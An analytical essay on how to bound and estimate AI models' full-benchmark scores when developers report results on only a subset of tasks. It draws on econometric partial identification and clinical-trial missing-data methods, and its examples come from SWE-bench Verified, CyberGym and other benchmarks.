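Some developers report pass@*k*, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Each task still counts as 0 or 1, so the same bounds apply, but only to the full-benchmark pass@*k* for that *k*. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its Cybench attempts and solved all 37 reported challenges at least once in 30 attempts. Its full-benchmark pass@1 is therefore between 86.0% and 93.5%, and its pass@30 is between 92.5% and 100%.

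When a benchmark averages over categories, a missing task counts for more in a small category. If category *c* has weight *w*<sub>c</sub> in the overall score and *m*<sub>c</sub> of its *N*<sub>c</sub> tasks are missing, the width of the range of possible scores is the sum of *w*<sub>c</sub> × *m*<sub>c</sub>/*N*<sub>c</sub> over all categories.

Anthropic's other hacking tests of Claude Opus 4.6 can serve as an illustration. The Claude Opus 4.6 card describes 15 web challenges, 22 in cryptography, 9 in attacking software on a remote server and 8 in reverse engineering. The results are 13 out of 13, 16 out of 18, 5 out of 7 and 6 out of 6. Anthropic did not explain there why ten challenges are missing from the results. The descriptions may just be out of date, since the card for Claude Opus 4 has the same numbers, and in a fifth category the newer card describes four challenges and reports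 five solved. But suppose the ten are genuinely missing:

| Method of averaging the four categories | Reported score | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All challenges count equally | 90.9% | 74.1% | 92.6% | 18.5 |
| All categories count equally | 90.1% | 72.5% | 92.2% | 19.7 |

A missing reverse-engineering challenge adds 1.9 points to the width under the first method and 3.1 under the second. The second method also requires a score for each category, not just the overall average, unless every category is missing the same share of its tasks.

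All these formulas assume that the results on the reported tasks would have been the same if the developer had also run the others. This is normally safe, because each task runs in its own environment. The Firefox test is an exception, since the model can look through the whole collection of crashes and choose which bugs to exploit. When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went up. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic hypothesised that the model had recognised those two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. A score on the reduced version therefore can't be used to calculate bounds for the original.

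### Scores that a few tasks dominate

The simple width also fails when one task can move the overall score by more than 1/*N*. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined a benchmark where this happens. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks in which an agent tries to make real software run faster. The score for each task is the agent's speedup divided by the speedup that a human expert achieved, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark combines these ratios with a harmonic mean, after raising any ratio below 0.001 to that floor:

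overall score = *N* / (sum of 1/ratio over all tasks)

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent matches the expert's speedup, and 2 if it achieves half that speedup. A task at the floor adds 1,000, which is more than the 497 that the other 497 tasks would add in total if the agent matched the expert on all of them.

As a result, a few bad tasks largely determine the score. Chen and colleagues studied eight agents and found that the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. A developer that left out those ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, would multiply its score by 2.4 to 5.7. On a pass-or-fail benchmark of the same size, leaving out ten tasks puts the lowest and highest possible full-benchmark scores only two percentage points apart.

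Bounds still exist, but they must be computed from the benchmark's scoring rule. The reported tasks add *n*/*s* to the sum. Each missing task adds at most 1,000, and close to nothing if the agent is vastly faster than the expert. The lowest possible score is therefore *N*/(*n*/*s* + 1,000*m*), and the highest is just under *Ns*/*n*.

For example, the agent that used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 across all 498 tasks, the best result of the eight. Its worst task had a ratio of 0.00134, and without that task it would have scored 0.339. Someone who saw only the score on the other 497 tasks would calculate a range from 0.202 to 0.339, which is about 0.137 wide, while the simple formula would give a width of 0.002.

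The width now also depends on the score and is greatest for the best agents. If an agent matched the expert on all 497 reported tasks, one missing task would leave a range from 0.333 to 1.002. For an agent with a reported score of 0.0313, the range would be only 0.0295 to 0.0314, because its sum is already so large that adding another 1,000 barely changes the score.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated the scores with a floor of 0.5, which limits each task's contribution to 2. Six of the eight agents changed rank. They offered the recalculation as a diagnostic and did not claim that 0.5 was the right floor. That floor would return the bounds to nearly their normal width. With one task missing, the agent that matched the expert would have a range from 0.998 to 1.002.

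The same procedure works for any scoring rule under which a better result on a task never lowers the overall score. Computing the overall score with every missing task at its worst possible result gives the lowest possible score, and computing it with every missing task at its best possible result gives the highest.

### Small random subsets

GPT-5's interval is narrow because OpenAI ran almost the whole benchmark. If an evaluator runs only a small part of a benchmark, the worst-case bounds rule out very few scores, even though the result on that part may be quite informative.

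CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. In each, an agent gets the description of a known security flaw and must write an input that triggers it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of testing on all of them at about $3,000 in API credits with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The paper therefore provides a random subset of 300 tasks and uses it to compare reasoning settings. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed 22.0% of the subset, or 66 tasks. The worst-case bounds on its full-benchmark score are 4.4% (66/1,507), if it failed all the other 1,207 tasks, and 84.5% (1,273/1,507), if it passed them all.

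Few people would take 84.5% seriously as a possible score, and sampling theory explains why. Chance picked the 300 tasks, so they are unlikely to differ much from the other 1,207. The standard error of a pass rate on a random subset is approximately

√[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]

The first factor reduces the standard error as the subset approaches the size of the full benchmark. Here the standard error is 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17.8% to 26.2%. The worst-case interval is almost ten times as wide.

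One such estimate can be checked, because Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort on the full benchmark. To find out whether the model had seen some of the flaws in training, they separated the results by disclosure date. It passed 108 of 1,394 tasks with flaws disclosed before its knowledge cutoff and 9 of 113 with flaws disclosed after it. Its overall score was therefore 117 of 1,507, or 7.8%, compared with 7.7% on the random subset. Some of this agreement is luck, since the confidence interval extended nearly three points either way. The worst-case bounds from the subset would have been 1.5% and 81.6%.

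This calculation works only if the tasks are drawn at random. If OpenAI had chosen its 23 excluded tasks that way, the same formula would put GPT-5's full-benchmark score within about 0.8 points of 74.9%. But OpenAI excluded the tasks that did not run properly on its machines, so sampling theory can't be used to estimate how GPT-5 would have scored on them.

It also doesn't apply to subsets designed to be representative. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, describes a subset of 200 CyberGym tasks chosen to represent all 1,507. Instead of sampling at random, the developers had a language model describe every task and used the descriptions for an initial screening. For four models, the pass rate on the subset was within one point of the pass rate on the full benchmark. This is good evidence that the subset is representative for similar models, but weaker evidence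 for a model with different strengths. The developers used the subset for routine testing and the full benchmark for final results.

Other subsets aren't meant to match the full benchmark's pass rate. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used ten tasks recommended by CyberGym's creators, some that leading agents usually solve and some that they rarely solve. The worst-case interval is 99.3 points wide. If five of the ten tasks are easy and five are hard, an agent that solves only the easy ones will score 50%. Its score on the full benchmark would depend on how many of the other 1,497 tasks are easy, which can't be determined from the ten.

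## Narrowing the interval with assumptions about the excluded tasks

The worst-case bounds allow the excluded-task pass rate, *q*, to be anything from 0 to 1. Most people would claim to know more than that. They may doubt that a model that solves three-quarters of a benchmark would fail all 23 missing tasks, or suspect that tasks that are hard to run are also hard to solve. Any such belief sets limits on *q*. If *q* lies between *q*<sub>low</sub> and *q*<sub>high</sub>, the full-benchmark score lies between

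(*n*/*N*)*s* + (*m*/*N*)*q*<sub>low</sub> and (*n*/*N*)*s* + (*m*/*N*)*q*<sub>high</sub>

For GPT-5, a ten-point change in *q* changes the full-benchmark score by only 0.46 points, so even loose limits on *q* give a fairly narrow range for that score.

However, the range is only as believable as the limits. Manski (2026) calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Under this law, stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. He offers no way to measure credibility, but if one assumption implies another, it can't be more likely to be true than the one it implies.

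The table lists six assumptions, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the result each gives for GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 of 500 tasks. The order is rough because some assumptions, such as the first two, don't imply each other.

| Assumption | Possible values of *q* | Full-benchmark score | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst-case bounds) | 0% to 100% | 71.5% to 76.1% | 4.6 |
| Excluded tasks are no easier (*q* ≤ *s*) | 0% to 74.9% | 71.5% to 74.9% | 3.4 |
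| Excluded tasks are no harder (*q* ≥ *s*) | 74.9% to 100% | 74.9% to 76.1% | 1.2 |
| *q* is within 20 points of *s* | 54.9% to 94.9% | 74.0% to 75.8% | 1.8 |
| The odds of passing differ by a factor of 2 at most | 59.9% to 85.6% | 74.2% to 75.4% | 1.2 |
| Tasks of equal difficulty are alike | Depends on results by difficulty | A single value | 0 |
| Missing at random (*q* = *s*) | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0 |

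### Assuming a direction

If the excluded tasks are no easier for the model than the reported ones, the reported score is the highest possible full-benchmark score:

(*n*/*N*)*s* ≤ full-benchmark score ≤ *s*

This assumption removes the 1.2 points of the interval above GPT-5's reported score. The lower bound stays at 71.5% because the assumption doesn't limit how much harder the excluded tasks could be.

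The assumption is best justified when the selection process favours the model, such as when developers remove failures after seeing the results. Exclusions made for technical reasons give weaker support. A project with fragile software dependencies might also have bugs that are harder to fix, but a bug whose tests need an internet connection can have a one-line fix. If many of the 23 excluded tasks are that easy, *q* could be higher than *s*, and the assumption would be false.

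Economists have used assumptions of this kind for decades. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper estimated how much schooling raises wages. People who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway, so simply comparing wages is misleading. The traditional solution is to find an instrumental variable, a characteristic that divides people into groups whose average wages would be equal if they all had the same schooling. Researchers often disagree about whether a given characteristic does this.

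Manski and Pepper replaced the equality with an inequality, which is easier to defend. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) illustrates the idea with test scores. It is plausible that, with equal schooling, people with high scores would earn at least as much on average as people with low scores, but hard to believe that the two groups would earn the same.

A related assumption, monotone treatment selection, is the closest match to *q* ≤ *s*. *Policy Relevant Treatment Effects with Multidimensional Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) defines it as the assumption that people who received a treatment would do at least as well on average as people who didn't, if both groups had the same treatment. For a benchmark, the reported tasks correspond to the people who received the treatment, and the excluded tasks to those who didn't.

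Assumptions about direction often do little to narrow the interval by themselves. Manski and Pepper found that their assumption about test scores barely narrowed their bounds on the returns to schooling, but that combining it with two other monotonicity assumptions made the bounds fairly tight. Similarly, for GPT-5, assuming that *q* ≤ *s* leaves a range of 3.4 points, but also assuming that *q* is within 20 points of *s* reduces the range to 0.9 points (74.0% to 74.9%).

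The opposite assumption, that the excluded tasks are no harder, makes the reported score a minimum:

*s* ≤ full-benchmark score ≤ (*n*/*N*)*s* + *m*/*N*

This assumption would be reasonable if the developer had removed tasks that its model saw during training, since the model would probably pass more of those than of the others, or if it had skipped tasks that nearly every model passes to save money. OpenAI gave no such reason for leaving out its 23 tasks. The assumption could also easily be false, because GPT-5 would have to pass at least 18 of the 23 in a single run. Passing 17 would make *q* 73.9%, one point too low.

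### Limiting the gap in percentage points

Someone with no opinion about the direction of the difference can still limit its size. If *q* is at most δ away from *s*, the full-benchmark score lies in the range

*s* ± (*m*/*N*)δ

For GPT-5 and a δ of 20 points, the second term is 0.046 × 20, or 0.92 points, which gives an interval of 74.0% to 75.8%. Because *q* must be between 0% and 100%, the formula needs adjusting when *s* + δ is above 100% or *s* − δ is below zero. For GPT-5, any δ above 25.1 points leaves the upper bound at its worst-case value of 76.1%.

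This approach also comes from Manski and Pepper, who used it to study how the death penalty affects murder rates and how laws allowing people to carry handguns affect crime. Such studies need an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Researchers usually get one by assuming that some quantity would have stayed exactly the same over time or been exactly the same in two places. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, ask why any of these equalities should hold exactly. Researchers often call them approximations without saying how far from equal the quantities could be, which choosing a value of δ specifies.

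Exact equality is especially hard to defend on a small set of tasks. In a single run, GPT-5 could score 73.9% on the excluded tasks (17 of 23) or 78.3% (18 of 23), but not 74.9%. Even if OpenAI had picked the 23 tasks at random, *q* would differ from *s* by more than 10 points in over a fifth of draws, and by more than 20 points in 2–3% of draws. A δ of 20 points leaves limited room for the excluded tasks to be systematically harder or easier, on top of the differences that chance would produce. A δ of 5 or 10 points would assume that the two groups are more alike than a random draw can guarantee.

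The assumption fails if the excluded tasks share a feature that strongly affects the model's performance. For instance, if GPT-5 failed all seven excluded Matplotlib tasks, it would have to pass at least 13 of the other 16 excluded tasks to stay within 20 points.

Assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose a reader assumes that *q* is no higher than *s*, but also believes, from other evidence, that GPT-5 would pass at least 80% of the excluded tasks. No value of *q* satisfies both. Dominitz and Manski point out that an empty range like this is informative, because it means at least one assumption is wrong.

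### Limiting the odds of passing

A gap of 20 points is proportionally larger for a model with a low score. GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% on the same 477 tasks, so a δ of 20 points would allow it to pass 28.7% of the excluded ones, more than three times its reported rate. The lower limit would be below zero, so it would have no effect.

Using odds avoids this. The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures, so GPT-5's odds on the reported tasks are about 3 to 1. Suppose that the odds on the excluded tasks are at most Γ times higher or lower. Converting the odds back into pass rates gives

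*s* / [*s* + Γ(1 − *s*)] ≤ *q* ≤ Γ*s* / [Γ*s* + 1 − *s*]

With Γ = 2, GPT-5's odds on the excluded tasks are between about 1.5 to 1 and 6 to 1, so *q* is between 59.9% and 85.6%, and the full-benchmark score is between 74.2% and 75.4%. For GPT-4o mini, *q* is between 4.5% and 16.0% with the same Γ.

Medical statisticians use a similar measure for clinical trials in which some patients drop out before anyone records whether they recovered. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, call it the informative missingness odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome among patients with missing results divided by the odds among patients with known results. One reason they prefer odds is that the resulting pass rate, or recovery rate, always falls between 0% and 100%.

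*Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* (Mavridis and White, 2019) gives an example with 100 patients, of whom 40 recovered, 20 did not, and 40 have no recorded outcome. An expert thinks that only 10 of the 40 patients with missing outcomes would have recovered. Their odds of recovery would then be 10/30, compared with 40/20 for the other patients, which is an odds ratio of 1/6. With this estimate, the recovery rate is 50% for all 100 patients, compared with 67% for those with known outcomes.

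An odds ratio of 1/2 means that the missing patients did worse, and a ratio of 2 means that they did better. Setting Γ to 2 allows any ratio from 1/2 to 2. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that tasks are missing at random, and as Γ increases without limit, the range approaches the worst-case bounds. Econometricians use similar parameters for other problems. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018), for example, uses one to move continuously from an exact independence assumption to Manski's no-assumption bounds.

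Γ = 2 is a stricter assumption than it may seem. In a single run, it requires GPT-5 to pass between 14 and 19 of the 23 excluded tasks. Even if those tasks were a random draw, the number passed would fall outside that range about one time in six.

### Comparing tasks of similar difficulty

All the assumptions so far treat the excluded tasks as one group. A developer might leave out a larger share of the hard tasks than of the easy ones, which would make *q* lower than *s* even if the excluded tasks differed in no other way. If each task has a difficulty label, an analyst can correct for this by assuming that excluded and reported tasks with the same label are alike.

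Let *N*<sub>c</sub> be the number of tasks of difficulty class *c* in the full benchmark, and *s*<sub>c</sub> the model's pass rate on the reported tasks in that class. Then

full-benchmark score = sum of (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*) × *s*<sub>c</sub> over all classes

This is the average of the pass rates for each class, weighted by each class's share of the full benchmark instead of its share of the reported subset.

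As an invented example, suppose GPT-5 scored 85% on 300 easy tasks and 57.8% on 177 hard ones, for an overall score of 74.9% on the 477 reported tasks. If 5 of the 23 excluded tasks were easy and 18 were hard, the model would be expected to pass about 15 of them, and its full-benchmark score would be 74.4%.

The calculation requires a difficulty label for every task, the names of the excluded tasks (or at least their number in each difficulty class) and the model's pass rate in each class. Readers can work out the pass rates if the developer publishes a result for each task. OpenAI's launch post doesn't break GPT-5's score down by difficulty, so an exact value can't be calculated from the published score alone.

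Without pass rates for each class, the assumption still gives a range, which in the invented example is 73.6% to 75.7%. Because most of the excluded tasks are hard, the full-benchmark score is lowest if GPT-5 passed all the easy reported tasks and only 32% of the hard ones. It is highest if GPT-5 passed all the hard reported tasks and 60% of the easy ones, but it is implausible that the model would do better on hard tasks than on easy ones. Assuming that it did at least as well on the easy tasks, in the same way that Manski and Pepper used test scores, lowers the upper limit to 74.9%.

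The assumption can fail because difficulty labels are coarse or because they measure difficulty for people. Two tasks that would each take a programmer an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model, for example if one requires judging whether a plot looks right. The excluded tasks could then be harder than the reported ones within every difficulty class, and adjusting for the labels would not reveal this.

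### Treating the tasks as missing at random

The strongest assumption is that *q* equals *s*, which the press comparison relies on. The formula then reduces to *s*, giving GPT-5 a single full-benchmark score of 74.9% instead of a range.

Statisticians distinguish two versions of the assumption that missing data resemble the observed data, which Mavridis and White explain using blood pressure readings. If an automatic monitor breaks down, the patients without readings should be much like the others, and the data are missing completely at random. If the chance of having a reading depends only on a patient's age, the data are missing at random, and comparing patients of the same age removes the bias. Neither version holds if, among patients of the same age, those who dropped out had worse blood pressure, in which case the data are missing not at random.

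The assumption *q* = *s* corresponds to the broken monitor, and comparing tasks by difficulty corresponds to comparing patients by age. Higgins and colleagues note that when a trial publishes only totals, nobody can adjust for age, so the practical choice is whether to treat the missing patients as similar to the others or as different. Readers of a launch post that gives only an overall score likewise cannot adjust for task difficulty and face the same choice about the excluded tasks.

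OpenAI left out the same 23 tasks for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the tasks were probably not excluded at random. OpenAI blames its infrastructure, but something about these tasks probably causes them to fail on it, and that might also affect whether a model can solve them.

Manski considers the assumption rarely credible when researchers merely observe a population, or when people drop out of an experiment. He sees a consensus for it only in an ideal randomized experiment, where chance alone determines which outcomes are missing. The benchmark equivalent is a subset that the evaluator draws at random, such as the 300 CyberGym tasks described earlier. The random draw makes the assumption sound, apart from sampling error.

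### Choosing δ and Γ

The published score does not determine the right value of δ or Γ. Medical researchers have the same problem with missing patient data, and both their solutions and their disagreements are useful here.

One option is to ask experts for a range of plausible values, as Mavridis and White recommend. Their example suggests asking for a count, because experts can more easily say how many of 40 missing patients would have recovered than name an odds ratio. For GPT-5, experts would estimate how many of the 23 excluded tasks it would pass. An answer of "between 12 and 20" corresponds to a Γ of about 3.

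The true value can still fall outside an expert's plausible range. In one example, Mavridis and White imagine experts who think the odds of success for missing patients are unlikely to be higher than for the others, and unlikely to be less than half as high. They take "unlikely" to mean a probability of about one in six at each end, so the true value has about a one-in-three chance of being outside the range. Applying the same limits to GPT-5 gives a full-benchmark score of 74.2% to 74.9%, but this range is not guaranteed to contain the true score.

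Another option is to use the reasons for the missing results. Higgins and colleagues sorted patients who had left trials of the antipsychotic haloperidol by their reason for leaving. They counted patients who left because the treatment wasn't working as failures, and those who left because they had responded well as successes. They assigned patients who had lost contact the average result for their treatment group. A benchmark analysis can likewise use a separate range of *q* for each reason. For example, a developer could treat tasks left out by a random draw as missing at random, and allow a wide δ for tasks that would not run.

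The haloperidol trials also show how much the choice can matter. Higgins and colleagues combined 17 trials, two of which were missing 41% and 50% of their outcomes. Among patients with known outcomes, those who took haloperidol were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those who took a placebo. When the researchers set the odds ratio for each treatment group to 2 or 1/2, this ratio of improvement rates stayed between 1.41 and 1.76 in all four combinations. In the worst case for the drug, where every missing haloperidol patient failed to improve and every missing placebo patient improved, it was between 0.94 and 1.08, depending on how the trials were weighted. The evidence therefore still supports haloperidol if the odds differ by a factor of two, but not in the worst case.

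Other conclusions are more fragile. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered* used the same values, 2 and 1/2, based on expert opinion. Its main analysis found that triggering ovulation with a drug multiplied the odds of pregnancy by 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no effect). In one of the four combinations, the estimate rose to 1.47 and the interval no longer included 1. A factor of 2 is therefore not automatically cautious and needs justification in each case.

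Someone who chooses δ after seeing the result can pick the value that gives the answer they want, so Mavridis and White advise deciding on the analyses in advance. Opoku and Banahene (2026) did this in *CleanScore*, which tests whether AI models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewritten versions. Because rewriting can itself make a question harder or easier, they measured that effect on a set of private questions and allowed the effect on the benchmark to differ from it by up to a margin, ρ. They fixed a list of values for ρ before seeing the results and showed the outcome for all of them.

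Someone checking a launch post already knows the scores, so the best substitute is to show a range of values and let readers choose:

| Assumption | Passes allowed in a single run on the 23 tasks | GPT-5's full-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 10 points | 15 to 19 | 74.4% to 75.4% |
| δ = 20 points | 13 to 21 | 74.0% to 75.8% |
| δ = 30 points | 11 to 23 | 73.5% to 76.1% |
| Γ = 2 | 14 to 19 | 74.2% to 75.4% |
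| Γ = 3 | 12 to 20 | 73.7% to 75.6% |
| Γ = 6 | 8 to 21 | 73.0% to 75.8% |

Dominitz and Manski propose a more formal way to avoid a single cutoff, which is to give each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Ordinary decision theory either includes a possibility or excludes it, so with a δ of 20 points, a gap of 19 points counts fully and a gap of 21 points doesn't count at all. Degrees of membership are more realistic, but they require choosing several numbers that are hard to justify instead of one.

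### Whether worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

Many researchers consider worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. Cochran held this view about surveys, and medical statisticians often say the same about trials. Higgins and colleagues call the extreme scenarios "rather unlikely", especially when many patients are missing. Mavridis and White similarly criticize a method that gives less weight to trials with a large gap between the best and worst cases. They consider it unrealistically conservative because both cases are implausible in most reviews.

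Manski quotes a version of the objection from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who writes that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence supports more. Someone who has good reason to think GPT-5 would pass most of the missing tasks, and still treats 71.5% as a serious possibility, is ignoring what they know.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the worst-case bounds as a forecast. But Molinari writes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that the aim is to make clear how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much comes from the assumptions. For GPT-5, the published data alone leave a range of 4.6 points. Assuming that *q* is within 20 points of *s* narrows the range to 1.8 points, and assuming that *q* equals *s* reduces it to a single score. A reader who sees only "74.9%" can't tell that it depends on the second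 assumption.

Manski adds that weak assumptions give people who disagree something they can all accept. Graham and Mowshowitz, who disagreed about counting the 23 tasks as failures, would both have to agree that GPT-5's score was between 71.5% and 76.1%. Their disagreement would then be about *q*, which evidence on the 23 tasks could help to estimate.

Testing the extreme cases is also a quick way to find out whether assumptions are needed. The protocol for a review of painkiller trials, *Opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, calls the worst case "typically implausible", but the reviewers still test it first. If a result holds, they conclude that missing data pose no risk of bias. If it doesn't, they try less extreme assumptions, starting with the mildest and making them harsher until the result changes. *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic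 methods* recommends testing both extremes in every review that combines trials.

The objection is strongest when a good assumption is available and the worst-case range is very wide. For the random CyberGym subset, the worst-case bounds on GPT-5's score were 80 points apart, while random sampling justified a range of about 8 points. Reporting only the wider range would lose most of the information from that test. Much less information would be lost by doing the same with the 23 tasks chosen for technical reasons.

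### Counting excluded tasks as failures

Counting every excluded task as a failure gives a lower bound on the full-benchmark score rather than an estimate, which should be about as likely to be too high as too low. For GPT-5, this lower bound is 71.5%. If *q* is within 20 points of *s*, GPT-5's full-benchmark score is between 2.5 and 4.4 points higher.

Some medical researchers use zero as their main assumption. In trials of methods for quitting smoking, they commonly assume that everyone who drops out is still smoking. This is plausible because people who have started smoking again may not want to report it, but Higgins and colleagues doubt that everyone who quits smoking stays in contact. For the haloperidol trials, Mavridis and White thought the truth probably lay between counting all missing patients as failures and ignoring them. For a benchmark, that is the range from (*n*/*N*)*s* to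 *s*, the same range that *q* ≤ *s* gives.

For GPT-5, zero would be a sensible estimate only if there were a reason to expect the model to fail all 23 tasks. OpenAI's list, which predates GPT-5's release, provides no such reason. A benchmark's organisers could still make a rule that missing tasks score zero, to discourage developers from leaving tasks out. The score would then be correct under the rule, but it would not measure how many of the tasks the model could solve.

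Anyone who scores the excluded tasks as zero should first check whether the developer has already done so. Mavridis and White describe a review of treatments for heavy drinking in which the reviewers meant to count missing patients as failures. One of the studies had already done this, and the reviewers corrected its results a second time. The same mistake is easy to make with GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published both 54.6% and 52.1%. The 52.1% already counts the excluded tasks as zero, so multiplying it by 477/500 would give 49.7%, which is lower than the model could have scored.

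## Finding evidence on how hard the excluded tasks are

The assumptions in the previous section limit *q* without using any results on the excluded tasks. When a developer names those tasks, readers can often set better limits on *q*, because other people have usually run them.

The best evidence would be the model's own results on the excluded tasks, from someone who can run them. Vals AI ran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold for an average of $0.27 per task, so running it on the 23 tasks OpenAI excluded should cost about $6. Vals AI's ranking gives GPT-5's overall score (69.0%) and its pass rates by difficulty, but not its result on each task. Someone working only from published documents therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

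### Other models' results on the same tasks

Epoch AI checked its 16 exclusions by looking at how other models had done on them. It used the public "bash-only" runs, in which the SWE-bench team tests every model with the same minimal scaffold and no tools except a command line. In version 1 of those runs, at least one model had solved 11 of the 16 tasks. Epoch AI also calculated that excluding the 16 tasks would change the reported score of GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, from 59.9% to 59.8%. It concluded that the real effect of its exclusions is probably far smaller than the 3.2-point maximum.

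The two percentages may have been swapped. In a single run on 500 tasks, 299 passes make 59.8% and 300 make 60.0%, so 59.9% is impossible. On 484 tasks, 289 passes make 59.7% and 290 make 59.9%, so 59.8% is impossible too. Swapping the figures makes both possible. GPT-5 Mini would then have passed 9 of the 16 excluded tasks (56%), compared with about 10 (63%) using the figures as printed. Either way, its pass rate on the excluded tasks was close to its pass rate on the others, so *q* = *s* would have been a good assumption for this model.

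The count of 11 out of 16 (69%) is weaker evidence about *q* because it combines the successes of many runs, and any single run may have solved only a few of the tasks. For the runs Epoch AI looked at, 69% is therefore an upper bound on the pass rate on the excluded tasks, not a typical one. The count does show that those 11 tasks can run properly and that a model can solve them.

Anyone can apply the same method to the 23 tasks that OpenAI named. The SWE-bench team publishes a pass or fail on every task for each system on its main leaderboard, which had 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified by 30 July 2026. The steps are:

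1. Choose systems whose scores are close to GPT-5's, preferably including some that use GPT-5 itself.
2. For each system, calculate the pass rate on the 23 excluded tasks and on the other 477.
3. Subtract the second rate from the first.
4. Add this gap to GPT-5's reported score to estimate *q*, and use the spread of gaps across systems to choose δ.

As an invented example, suppose a system passed 360 of the 477 tasks (75.5%) and 15 of the 23 (65.2%). The gap is −10.3 points, which would put GPT-5's *q* at 64.6% and its full-benchmark score at 74.4%. One task changes the rate on the 23 by 4.3 points, so the gap from a single system is unreliable, and it is better to use several systems.

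Nobody appears to have published this count for OpenAI's 23 tasks, but overall scores provide a small part of the answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on all 500 tasks in Vals AI's tests, so it failed only 15 and must have passed at least eight of OpenAI's 23. Those eight can therefore run properly in Vals AI's setup, but we can't infer much from this about how a much weaker model would do on them. Epoch AI's count can't substitute for the missing one, because its 16 tasks leave out at least seven of OpenAI's 23.

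It also helps to compare excluded tasks with reported ones from the same project. The software developer Simon Willison counted 231 tasks from the web framework Django among the 500, and 34 from Matplotlib. OpenAI left out 2 of the Django tasks, 7 of the Matplotlib tasks and 3 of the 10 from Pylint. Django makes up almost half of the 477 reported tasks but less than a tenth of the excluded ones, so a system that is unusually good at Django would have a negative gap even if the excluded tasks were typical of their projects. Comparing the 7 excluded Matplotlib tasks with the other 27 would show whether those 7 are unusually hard for that project.

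### Failures caused by the testing environment

If a developer excluded a task because even the reference solution failed, the same defect, rather than the model, may have caused the failures that others published on that task. In its post on dropping the benchmark, OpenAI gave the Python version and the operating system (Linux or Windows) as examples of what can cause such failures.

A pass is therefore more informative than a failure, because it shows that the environment worked, at least on that occasion. A failure could come from either the model or the environment, and environment failures are most likely on excluded tasks. Because *q* is defined on the assumption that the tasks run properly, counting every published failure makes the estimate of *q* too low.

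Missing results add to the problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) collected the published runs of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that three had results for only 443 to 499 of the 500 tasks, because of timeouts or infrastructure failures. The leaderboard counts a missing result as a failure. If such gaps tend to occur on tasks that are difficult to run, they will be more common among the 23 excluded tasks than among the rest.

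The simplest precaution is to check whether any system has passed each excluded task. If one has, a comparable system's failure is reasonable evidence that the task is hard. If none has, the task may be very hard or may never have run properly, so its result should stay unknown unless someone shows that the reference solution passes in the same environment.

Suppose a system similar to GPT-5 passed 14 of the 23 tasks and failed nine, five of which nobody has solved. Its pass rate is 61% if those five failures are genuine, but 83% if the environment caused them and the system would otherwise have solved all five. Using these rates as the limits on *q* puts GPT-5's full-benchmark score between 74.3% and 75.3%.

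Recent runs are safer to use than old ones. According to Epoch AI, the SWE-bench developers have fixed many environment problems over time for the official leaderboard, though some may remain. The SWE-bench team also warns that versions 1 and 2 of its bash-only results are not necessarily comparable, because models issue commands differently in each.

### Tasks that every comparable system solves, or none

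Other systems' published results are a better guide to GPT-5's result on some of the 23 excluded tasks than on others. If every system of similar strength has solved a task, GPT-5 would probably solve it too, and if none has, it would probably fail. If half have solved it, GPT-5's odds are roughly even, judging by those results.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten highest-scoring systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which solved 77.3% of the tasks on average. All ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, all ten failed the same 51, and they disagreed on the other 164.

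The published results also show how well such agreement predicts another system's result. When Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to the top twenty, all twenty had solved the same 250 tasks and failed the same 41. So each system ranked 11th to 20th must have solved at least 250 (88%) of the 285 tasks that the top ten all solved, and at most 10 (20%) of the 51 that the top ten all failed. These are worst cases, and most of these ten systems probably matched the top ten more closely. They are a suitable comparison for GPT-5 because the systems ranked 9th to 20th scored between 72.4% and 75.6%.

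The excluded tasks can be sorted into the same three groups. The lowest likely number of passes is the number of tasks that every system solved, and the highest also counts the tasks that only some solved. If the 23 tasks split in about the same proportions as the whole benchmark, 13 would be solved by all ten systems, 8 by some and 2 by none. GPT-5 would then be expected to pass between 13 and 21, which gives a full-benchmark score of 74.1% to 75.7%. The previous section reached almost the same range by assuming that *q* was within 20 points of *s*, but here the limits come from published results. The actual split isn't known, and if OpenAI's infrastructure problems tend to affect hard tasks, more of the 23 will be in the group that no system solved.

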